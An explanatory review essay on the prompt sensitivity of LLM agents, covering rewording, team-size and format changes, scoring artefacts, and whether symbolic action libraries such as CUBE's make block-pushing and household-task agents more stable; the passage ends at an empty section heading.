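# How stable are prompt-driven LLM agents, and do symbolic concept libraries make them more stable?

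## Prompt-driven agents, symbolic concepts and the claim about them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model repeatedly reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do next. The model only turns text into text, so something else has to connect it to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls that part the harness. It is ordinary code that builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and repeats these steps until the task ends. Examples of LLM agents include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a program that moves a piece around a game board by asking a model for each move.

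Researchers do not agree on a narrower definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic in which the model directs its own process and tool use. For van Duijn and colleagues, an agent must also adapt its behaviour to the feedback it gets. An agent with a fixed model and prompt and no memory of earlier attempts might not meet that last requirement. Experimenters study many such agents, so the broad sense is more useful.

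A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. A policy can be a lookup table, a hand-written rule ("push the nearest block") or a trained network. It can also be an LLM with a prompt, which takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. The rule is then implicit in the model and the prompt together, so an edit to the prompt is, strictly speaking, an edit to the policy. Most such edits should make no difference to what the agent does, and only experiments can show how often they do.

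### One block, two designs

*CUBE* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a grid world in which agents push blocks into a goal zone. Heavy blocks need several agents. In the prompt that *COOP²* (2026) uses for the same world, the rule for a block of weight 2 is that "2 agents must push simultaneously from same side". An agent's basic moves are UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and STAY.

In this example, the goal column is on the right, and a block of weight 2 is three cells short of it. Agent A stands against the block's left side. Agent B is in the next row, one cell further left than agent A.

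One design is a prompt-driven policy, in which the model's text is the action. At every step, the harness describes the board to each agent's model, the model outputs one of the five moves, and the harness carries it out. Suppose both models output RIGHT. B steps up to the block while A pushes alone, so the block doesn't move. If both output RIGHT again, the block starts to slide, and three such steps move it to the goal. But A's next prompt shows that its push failed, so the model may well output UP, sending A to try another side. Then B pushes alone. Nothing in the system prevents the agents from continuing to push at different times for the rest of the game.

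In the other design the model picks from symbolic actions. A symbolic action is a named action with arguments, which ordinary code turns into basic moves. CUBE has a library of them for the same grid, including MoveToBlock, Rendezvous and Push. Each model now writes a short plan:

- MoveToBlock(block 2, left side)
- Rendezvous(block 2, left side, 2 agents)
- Push(block 2, 3 steps)

A controller, also ordinary code, checks whether each action is allowed and carries it out. It moves B to the block, holds A in place until two agents are there, and then issues RIGHT to both of them three times. If B never arrives, the controller times out and A's model has to plan again. This prevents the missed timing and takes only two model calls, whereas the prompt-driven agents needed at least eight.

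Both designs still have a prompt, though, and in either one an unlucky rewording could lead B's model to pick a different block, leaving A waiting in vain. The named actions prevent a bad answer from causing the task to fail through bad timing or illegal moves, but a bad choice of plan can still make it fail.

Symbolic concepts also contain knowledge. The person who wrote Rendezvous understood heavy blocks, and one could give the prompt-driven agents the same knowledge by telling them to wait beside a heavy block until their partner arrives. If an experiment leaves out that instruction, we can't tell from its results whether the symbolic form or the knowledge helped.

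### The claim

Nourzad, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the claim in two parts in *DR. WELL*, a workshop paper on a block-pushing team with a shared symbolic record. The first is that policies that take raw LLM output as the action are fragile, because they depend on the prompt's phrasing and often fail when the number of agents or the environment changes. The second is that a shared vocabulary of concepts makes agents generalise better and makes their plans easier to interpret.

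Such a vocabulary is a concept library, a reusable set of named objects, relations and actions from which agents compose plans. Some researchers use "concept" more narrowly, to mean a small program joined to a neural network. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Every symbol in them needs grounding, a link to the thing it stands for. In the example, code has to work out which cells count as the left side of block 2.

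Either half of the claim could be true without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Prompt-driven agents might be fragile, and agents with named actions just as fragile, because the same model reads the same prompt in both. Or current models might handle rewording well and still do better with named actions, for reasons unrelated to stability.

Symbolic agents came long before LLMs, and their known difficulties are also a reason to doubt that symbolic concepts will make LLM agents more stable. Lassiter and Bent recount two that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described in 1995: translating the real world into symbols accurately and in time, and representing real processes so that an agent can reason with the result. The translation is easy in block-pushing, because the world is already a grid of labelled things, but it is harder in a kitchen.

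The claim that symbolic concepts make agents more interpretable needs its own test. A log entry such as Push(block 2, 3 steps) is easier to read than a column of RIGHTs, and it shows what the agent was attempting. But it doesn't show why the model chose block 2, and neither would measuring success rates.

### What "fragile" runs together

The word "fragile" in the claim covers three different changes, and they do not call for the same response from a good agent.

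Rewording the prompt is the cleanest test of stability. "Push block 2 to the right-hand column" and "get block 2 to the column on the right" mean the same thing, so any systematic difference in results is a defect. Such defects can be large. *Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a small pilot on agents that had no set task. In an education scenario, the model Qwen produced a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording, and in all of them under another. Each wording had only ten runs, but a difference between none and all ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

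Changing the number of agents changes the problem. A third agent on the board can handle another block, but it also adds traffic. A lower score may only mean that the task got harder, and whether a team coped with the change can depend on which score is used. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a team from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. On the paper's efficiency measure, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini from 95.4% to 46.8%.

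"A different environment" is the loosest of the three. It can mean anything from a change of format that leaves the meaning alone, which is close to rewording, to added walls, new objects or new rules. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, with release dates up to mid-2026, on a customer-service benchmark and a general-assistant benchmark. They scored the models separately on paraphrased instructions and on format changes such as renamed parameters, reordered data fields and different date formats. Most models scored near the maximum under the format changes, but their scores still differed under paraphrase, where the newest models generally did somewhat better. I take this as decent evidence that sensitivity to wording and sensitivity to format are distinct, although the researchers caution that their format changes cover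 only some of what agents meet in practice. They did not vary team size.

Experiments can mix these changes by accident. In CUBE, a single number, n, sets the team size, the block weights and the grid size. This gives a simple scale of difficulty, but if an agent does worse at n = 16 than at n = 4, that result alone doesn't show whether the extra teammates, the heavier blocks or the longer distances caused the drop.

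### Spread

Sensitivity to rewording is usually measured by the spread, which is the best score minus the worst score over a set of prompts with the same meaning. If an agent succeeds in 80% of games under one wording, 74% under a second and 51% under a third, its spread is 80 − 51 = 29 points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined the spread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* for changes in formatting, such as capital letters and separators, but it also applies to changes in wording.

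A spread measured over a few prompts is a lower bound, because trying another prompt can only widen it. Sclar and colleagues point this out for their own samples of ten formats. But noise can inflate the measured spread. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed, so a 4-point spread over single runs may not reflect wording at all. The 29-point spread in the example is well above that range.

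In one benchmark, agent design affected scores much more than prompt wording did. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests agents that stand in for participants in psychology-style studies. It found differences of at most 8.8 points between three wordings of one agent's prompt, and of more than 32 points between agent designs.

Instead of the spread, Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio of accuracy over the paraphrases to accuracy under the original prompt, capped at 1. The two measures can give very different results. If the 80% wording is the original, the other two average 62.5% and the ratio is 0.78. If the 51% wording is the original, the others average 77% and the agent gets a perfect robustness score of 1, although the spread is still 29 points. The ratio measures whether rewording lowers accuracy relative to the original prompt, which is useful for someone with a deployed prompt, but the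 spread is a better fit for the claim about fragility.

Neither measure means much without the success rate beside it. An agent that scores 3%, 2% and 2% has a spread of only 1 point but is useless. This matters when comparing the two designs, because agents with only basic operations sometimes fail almost completely. In *SheetMind* (2025), a system that edits spreadsheets, an agent restricted to basic operations passed 18 tasks, all of which the unedited spreadsheet already passed. Rewording that agent's prompt could hardly have lowered its score much further, so the agent would have looked very stable.

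### Team-size transfer

Team-size transfer is how well a policy built or tuned for one number of agents works with another number. When success drops at the new size, part of the drop may be due to a harder game rather than poor transfer. Suppose a policy tuned for four agents succeeds in 80% of games with four and 60% with six, while a policy tuned for six succeeds in 64% with six. Of the 20-point drop, 16 points reflect the harder game and 4 reflect poor transfer.

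In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) ran this kind of comparison with trained networks instead of LLMs. Their agents collect objects on a grid, each with an instruction about which region to work in. The researchers took one agent's policy from a trained team of four and copied it to every member of teams of three to eight. On average, teams of three collected about as much as teams trained at that size, and teams of four and five did slightly worse. Teams of six and eight had no such baseline because training at those sizes was impractical. With five possible instructions per agent, a team of eight has 390,625 combinations. For those sizes, the paper has only maps of where the agents collected objects. The maps show that the agents kept to their regions, but not how much better a team trained at that size would have done.

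Some networks cannot run at another team size at all. An earlier version of the same system had one input channel for each agent's position plus two more, so a network for four agents had six channels and could not take a fifth agent. Takahagi and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all nearby agents into one channel. However, *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) includes a method that takes any number of agents and still does much worse with numbers other than the four it trained with. Similarly, one can always add a line for a fifth agent to an LLM system's prompt, and the system will run, but it may perform badly.

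For LLM teams there is often no policy "tuned for six" to serve as the reference. *Silo-Bench* (2026) uses a single agent that has all the information, and computes the share of its success that a team loses:

coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

If the single agent solves 80% of tasks and the team 40%, the loss is 0.5, or half of the single agent's performance. Teams of two lost 15–49% of single-agent performance, and teams of fifty lost 80–100% on the two harder levels of task. Comparing the team with a single agent separates the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the task. It does not show whether named actions would have reduced the loss.

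### The comparison the claim needs

To test whether symbols make agents more stable, one has to run both designs with the same model, the same information and the same task, and then vary the wording or the team size in both. Here are invented success rates for three ways this could come out:

| Design | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text is the action | 80 | 74 | 51 | 29 |
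| Named actions, outcome X | 88 | 85 | 79 | 9 |
| Named actions, outcome Y | 95 | 89 | 66 | 29 |
| Named actions, outcome Z | 70 | 69 | 67 | 3 |

The claim predicts outcome X. In outcome Y, named actions perform better under every wording but are no more stable. In outcome Z, they are more stable but perform worse under two of the three wordings. An experiment with only one wording fills a single column of this table, so it cannot distinguish X from Y. The same table works for team size, with four, six and eight agents in place of the wordings.

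So for any experiment cited to support the claim, it is worth asking what the researchers varied, what they held fixed, and whether they ran both designs.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, do well on the last two. They had 14 models play NetHack, a dungeon game, with basic commands, a library of 78 named skills written as code, or both. Only the list of actions and their descriptions differed, while the game settings, observation format and prompt template stayed the same. All agents, including those with only basic commands, got the same tracked inventory and map. Average progress through the game was 0.69% with basic commands, 1.98% with skills and 1.88% with both. All of these agents were far from finishing the game, but skills nearly tripled average progress across the 14 models, which is a solid result for named actions.

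The researchers varied the list of actions but used one prompt template and one player, so the result shows how well the agents performed and gives little evidence about stability under rewording or a change of team. It does show that skill-based agents depend on which skills the library contains, a dependence that prompt-driven agents lack. When the researchers removed families of skills, performance generally fell more for agents that had only skills than for agents that could fall back on basic commands. In one game, GPT-5 had both and got stuck in a vault where a guard wanted it to drop its gold. No skill in the library did that, so after several useless calls GPT-5 dropped the gold with a basic command, walked out along the corridor, and went back to using skills.

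## Rewording a question: a flaw in the model or in the scoring?

Most of the evidence that language models are sensitive to wording comes from tests of single questions, not of agents. Researchers ask a model the same question in several wordings and compare the scores. These tests isolate wording well because nothing else changes. But the scores depend on how the answers are scored as well as on what the model writes, and some of the largest reported effects come partly from the scoring.

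### Large gaps in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Sclar and colleagues released FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst format of a prompt. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. It changes only the formatting, including the spacing and the numbering of options, and keeps the words the same. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so FormatSpread tries formats on small batches of questions. It uses half of its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and it tries the most promising formats on more batches.

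Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a separate run with 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole requests instead. They took a set of everyday chatbot requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated how likely each answer was to be better than a reference answer. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.86% with the best wording of each request and 9.38% with the worst.

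Cao and colleagues computed that gap by picking the best and worst wording separately for each request and then averaging, so it differs from the spread in the previous section. Suppose a model succeeds on request 1 only under wording A, and on request 2 only under wording B. Each wording scores 50%, so the spread is zero, but the gap by their method is 100 points. No one could have gained 45 points on Llama-2 by switching to a single better template.

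Noise also widens this gap, just as it widens a spread, and a judge's verdicts can be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning. The two prompts favoured the same answer on only eight of ten questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and on seven when GPT-4.1-mini was.

### What a judge changes

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from two crude scoring methods. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, varying the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how the prompt asks for an answer.

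One of the crude methods is log-likelihood scoring. The scoring program checks how probable the model makes each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the answer, so the model never writes an answer itself. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", then "A", "B", "C" and "D" are all improbable as first words, and the most probable of the four may have little to do with the answer the model would have written.

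The other is rigid matching, which compares the written answer with a reference word by word or by a fixed pattern. If the reference is "doctor" and the model writes "physician", the answer gets no credit. A template that leads the model to write "physician" therefore looks worse than it is.

Hua and colleagues replaced both with a judge, a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers mean the same. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. With four options, 25% is what guessing would give, so under the worst template the method was probably measuring nothing. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With the judge it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge,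 which must be a mistake, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart.)

They also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two templates give identical rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The last column below comes from human markers, who reviewed one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

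| Benchmark | Rank correlation, old scoring | Rank correlation, judge, same models | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge makes the rankings more stable on every benchmark where the old scoring was poor. It makes no difference on MATH, because the old scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions. So the instability comes from crude matching, which careful automatic marking also avoids. The result doesn't depend on the particular judge, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave almost the same scores on ARC-Challenge.

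On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the improvement is smaller than it appears in the paper's main comparison. The paper compares 0.15 under the old scoring with 0.90 under the judge, but the 0.90 includes three commercial models that the old scoring didn't cover. For the same four open models, the figure under the judge is 0.50.

Hua and colleagues take the human marks as further evidence of stability, but the marks can equally be read as evidence of instability. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right under at least one of the 12 templates. On GPQA, 48% did. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge barely changed, yet 14% of its sampled answers there changed mark at least once. The average can stay nearly the same because a template that makes some right answers wrong also makes some wrong answers right.

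Random variation between runs explains only part of this. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings, for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, answers disagreed more often between wordings than between repeats. On TruthfulQA, for example, answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern of steady averages and changing answers in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed.

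The artefact argument is therefore convincing for averages but much less so for individual answers. It also does little to explain the 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues found, because they already used a judge.

Some of the sensitivity may come from the prompts themselves. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that performance varies more when a prompt gives minimal instructions and leaves the form of the answer open. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell if a software version meets a stated constraint, is consistent with this. Its prompt requires the answer to end in "true" or "false", and accuracy shifted by at most 4.2 points across three phrasings. Accuracy also differed by up to 3.3 points between repeated runs with nothing changed.

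### How two wordings lead to different probabilities

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why rewording a question changes a model's answers. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer represents the prompt as a list of D numbers, called the hidden state. The rest of the model turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The part of the model after any layer is therefore a function from D numbers to probabilities, which can be analyzed with calculus.

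Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀ be the difference between them. Let y be a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option, and π(y | h) the probability the model gives it. The gradient ∇log π(y | h₀) is a list of D slopes, one for each number in the hidden state. Each slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability changes as that number changes. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the function as a straight line near h₀:

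log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The dot means multiplying each slope by the matching entry of Δh and adding up the results. The expansion leaves out terms that shrink with the square of Δh, so it is accurate only when the two hidden states are close.

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits how large the right-hand side can be:

|∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

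Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If either length were close to zero, the two prompts would give nearly equal probabilities.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2, and Δh is (2, 1). The log probability changes by 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which multiplies the probability by about 2.2, for instance from 30% to 67%. The upper limit on the change is 0.54 × 2.24, or about 1.2. If Δh is (2, 5) instead, the limit rises to 2.9, but the change is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart and still give a token the same probability, if they differ in a direction that doesn't affect that token's probability.

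Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. An image classifier they trained for comparison tended to pull pictures of the same class together over most of its layers, whereas the language models pushed prompts with the same meaning apart. In Llama3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slopes shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the upper limit rose.

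That shows only that large differences are possible, as the (2, 5) example makes clear. A distance of 70 may also be too far for a straight-line approximation. So Liu and Chu also ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of the other prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters.

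This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state, but almost any account would predict this result, since copying one computation into another makes their results more alike. The experiment doesn't explain why training leaves the two prompts so far apart. A probability can also change without changing the answer. If the correct option drops from 90% to 60%, it is still the most probable.

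### Training on many wordings

One remedy is to train a model on several wordings of each example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, examines what happens during such training and tries to improve on it.

The thesis first separates two kinds of sensitivity: some templates are worse on nearly every example, and some are worse only on particular examples. Its measure of the second kind is

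interaction fraction = 1 − (spread between template averages ÷ average best-to-worst gap per example)

In the case above with two requests and two wordings, the fraction is 1 − 0 ÷ 100 = 1, because neither wording is better overall. Across 11 test datasets and four models, the fraction averaged 54%. Comparing only the templates' average scores would therefore miss more than half of the sensitivity, which helps explain how Hua and colleagues could find steady averages and changing answers in the same data.

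In training, each wording of an example produces its own gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each of the model's parameters. Standard training averages these gradients. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients of at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. This conflict is moderate, since five gradients with random signs would disagree in sign on about 94% of parameters.

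Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves the clashes in three steps. It sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient to zero, sums the remaining values for each parameter to find whether the total is positive or negative, and then averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give 4, 3 and −2 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 1.67 and Prompt-TIES gives 3.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, zeroes a random 20% instead of the smallest and scales up the rest.

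On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, both methods roughly halved the variation across templates for a given example. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also became more accurate than with any other training method, but the 1-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared with two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those through a small set of added parameters, and suspects that merging gradients one parameter at a time doesn't suit that technique. The gap between the best and worst template hardly narrowed anywhere. Consistent answers could also be wrong. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples, and Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template in four of them, but one of those four answers was incorrect.

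The thesis also suggests that log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity as well as create it. When Sadrieh switched to it from marking written answers, the gaps between templates became smaller, whereas Hua and colleagues found that it made them larger. One possible reason for the difference is that Sadrieh's models had just been trained on short answers in the expected form, so the options were natural continuations of the prompt.

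### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, is the broadest recent measurement that includes commercial models. The researchers altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst alteration of each kind. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 5.66 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Typos, split words and similar noise lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. This matches Liu and Chu's finding that typos usually moved hidden states further than paraphrases did.

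GPT-5 is the exception, since none of the six open models in the same comparison lost more than 1.2 points when questions were paraphrased. Its minimal reasoning setting may explain its larger loss, but the experiment didn't include a run with more reasoning. Writing out its reasoning helped Claude only a little, reducing its average loss under three kinds of word-level noise from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

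Both models date from 2025. *AlienBench* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much closer to the current frontier, but its task has no correct answers. The models describe a creature from another planet and are scored on how far it departs from life on Earth. Across six wordings of the prompt, Claude's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Some of the wordings differ slightly in meaning (one mentions that the creature "evolved"), so not all of the variation is a defect. But wording clearly still affects what these models write when a prompt leaves them a lot of freedom.

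Recent evidence is mixed for questions with fixed answer options. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision problems and found no reliable shift in how often four models made the type of choice under study. This is again an average, so individual choices may have changed in both directions. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal task when the prompt included worked examples in a standard format, and to 45.5% under a simpler prompt. The correct answer was "yes" for about half the questions. Removing examples is a bigger change than a paraphrase, but a lenient judge could not have marked the wrong answers correct, because the model answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no".

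### When the answer is an action

A judge can accept a synonym, but an environment executes an action as given. If a model in the block-pushing game writes "go east" instead of RIGHT, a judge would treat the two as equivalent, but a simple harness would reject the move and the agent would lose a turn.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example from older models. The prompt describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis in JSON, a text format for programs, under the key "answer". The model complied when given the original wording. When the prompt's vocabulary changed, it still gave the correct diagnosis, but under the key "My answer is". A program that looks for "answer" would find nothing, though a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

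Rigid matching, which only distorts scores in a benchmark, therefore causes real failures in an agent. Log-likelihood scoring doesn't, because an agent that acts on written text doesn't use it. Gemma-2's fall to 25% is thus not evidence of how such an agent would behave.

Format failures are also fairly easy to fix. The harness can accept common variants, restrict the model's output to legal moves, or ask again after an invalid move. Symbolic actions need this at least as much as basic moves do, because Push(block 2, 3 steps) has more parts to get wrong than RIGHT. These failures are therefore a reason to improve the harness, but not a reason to prefer either design.

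However, a better harness cannot fix changed decisions, which are what remained when human markers replaced the crude scoring. Changed decisions may also matter more for an agent than for a benchmark. Suppose a rewording spoils one decision in twenty and improves another one in twenty. Over a thousand separate questions, the two effects cancel out. But in a 20-step task where every step has to be right, an agent that otherwise makes no mistakes gains nothing from the improvements and would finish without a spoiled decision only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

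Few tasks are that strict. An agent can often reach the goal by more than one route, and it may correct a mistake after seeing the result, but single-answer tests allow neither. They provide good evidence that rewording changes decisions. Measuring how many of those changes end in a failed task requires paraphrase tests on acting agents.

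## Rewording the instructions of an agent that acts over many steps

If rewording causes errors at random steps, its cost grows with the length of the task. Let e be the chance of a fatal error at each step, and assume that what happens at one step doesn't affect the chance at the next. Over n steps,

success rate = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the error rate per step, e, is 2% under one wording and 4% under another. On single questions, a difference of 2 points is hard to tell from noise. But over many steps, the second wording lowers the success rate substantially, from 90% to 82% over 5 steps, from 67% to 44% over 20, and from 36% to 13% over 50.

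Real errors are rarely this independent, and agents can recover from some of them. The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster. If an agent misreads its goal in 4% of games and gets every step wrong in those games, its error rate per step is 4%, yet it succeeds in 96% of games. In other cases, nearly all the errors fall on one essential step, so a single misread word can spoil most games even if the agent does everything else perfectly. In the most detailed paraphrase test on acting agents, most errors were misread words.

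### Household chores in 29 kinds of paraphrase

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent gets a goal such as "put some book on sidetable", a description of what it can see, and a list of commands it may give. It starts in the middle of a room without knowing what is in the drawers or on the tables. In one game, the agent goes to the dining table, sees a book among a dozen other things, takes it, and then has to find the side table and put the book there. A game lasts at most 50 steps.

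ALFWorld builds all its goals from 12 templates. Kim and colleagues took 226 goals and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, paraphrase each one in 29 ways. Nine of these change the request around the nouns, two change the nouns, and 18 combine a change of each sort. Here are some of them:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | put a book in sidetable |
| Verb | set a book in the sidetable |
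| Request becomes a wish | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Request becomes a question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Request becomes a hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Extra word beside each noun | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| New nouns | put a novel in the end table |

The game, the commands and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Experiments with two-player games rename the commands, which is a different test. Three people checked a sample of 328 paraphrases. After settling the disagreements, Kim and colleagues counted 97% as instructions for the same task.

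They tested five prompted models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They also tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning with each of four reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA). None of these models is near the current frontier. The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the agents. The last column gives the success rate with new nouns as a share of the original success rate.

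| Agent | Original goals | Only the request reworded | Extra word | New nouns | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, prompted | 80.7 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 54.0 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 5.9 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 86.0 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 75.8 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 | 26% |
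| Qwen2.5 7B, GiGPO | 95.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StraTA | 92.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, StraTA | 91.6 | 84.4 | 71.3 | 7.0 | 8% |

Agents lost between 21% and 52% of their original success rate, averaged over all 29 kinds of paraphrase. That average depends heavily on which kinds are included, because the ten that introduce new nouns account for most of the loss. Those ten also replace the object and its destination together, so the results don't show how much a single synonym lowers the success rate.

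The fine-tuned agents lost the most points. With new nouns, the GiGPO agent lost 84 points and Mistral Small lost 37. But the prompted Qwen2.5 7B kept a smaller share of its success rate than the four agents trained from the same model, so fine-tuning probably didn't create the weakness with unfamiliar nouns. It raised success with familiar nouns but didn't remove that weakness. It also seems to have helped with milder changes. With an extra word beside each noun, the GiGPO agent kept 91% of its success rate, while the prompted Qwen2.5 7B kept only 67%. The three prompted models with 14 billion parameters or more kept 39% to 55% with new nouns, so size helps, but not nearly enough.

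Some of these failures are arguably reasonable. Among the changes to the request, questions and hints lowered success most, and an agent could reasonably take "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a question rather than a request. Some of the new nouns are also narrower than the old ones, such as "novel" for "book". An agent asked for a novel can't tell whether "book 3" is one, so it is sensible to look around for a better match first. A few other nouns are obscure, such as "cackleberry" for "egg". Kim and colleagues kept these to test rare but valid synonyms.

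The pattern held in a second environment, ScienceWorld, where agents do school science experiments in text. Four fine-tuned agents averaged 50.9 out of 100 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with only the request reworded, and 29.9 with new nouns.

### Overfitting to the training prompt

Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning can make an agent dependent on the prompt it trained on. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) called this "prompt overfitting" in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They define an agent as overfitting if it earns significantly more reward with its training prompt than with another prompt that contains the same information.

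The study used four such prompts for two text environments, a grid world and a set of household tasks. The first prompt listed the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. The second changed the order, the third used tags like those in a web page's code, and the fourth was ordinary prose. Two small models were trained with only the first prompt. On the household tasks, their success rates with that prompt rose from at most 45% before training to above 90% after it, but fell sharply with the other prompts.

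Aissi and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a penalty added during training. It applies unless the model's hidden states for the same situation under two different prompts are closer to each other, by a set margin, than to the hidden state for a different situation. This directly targets the gap that Liu and Chu later measured between prompts with the same meaning. The penalty improved success with unfamiliar prompts, including one kept out of training.

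Kim and colleagues' agents had much less trouble with changed sentence structure. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Aissi and colleagues changed the layout of the whole prompt, while Kim and colleagues changed one sentence inside a fixed layout. Most of the models in the later experiment were also several times larger.

### Objects the agents saw but did not take

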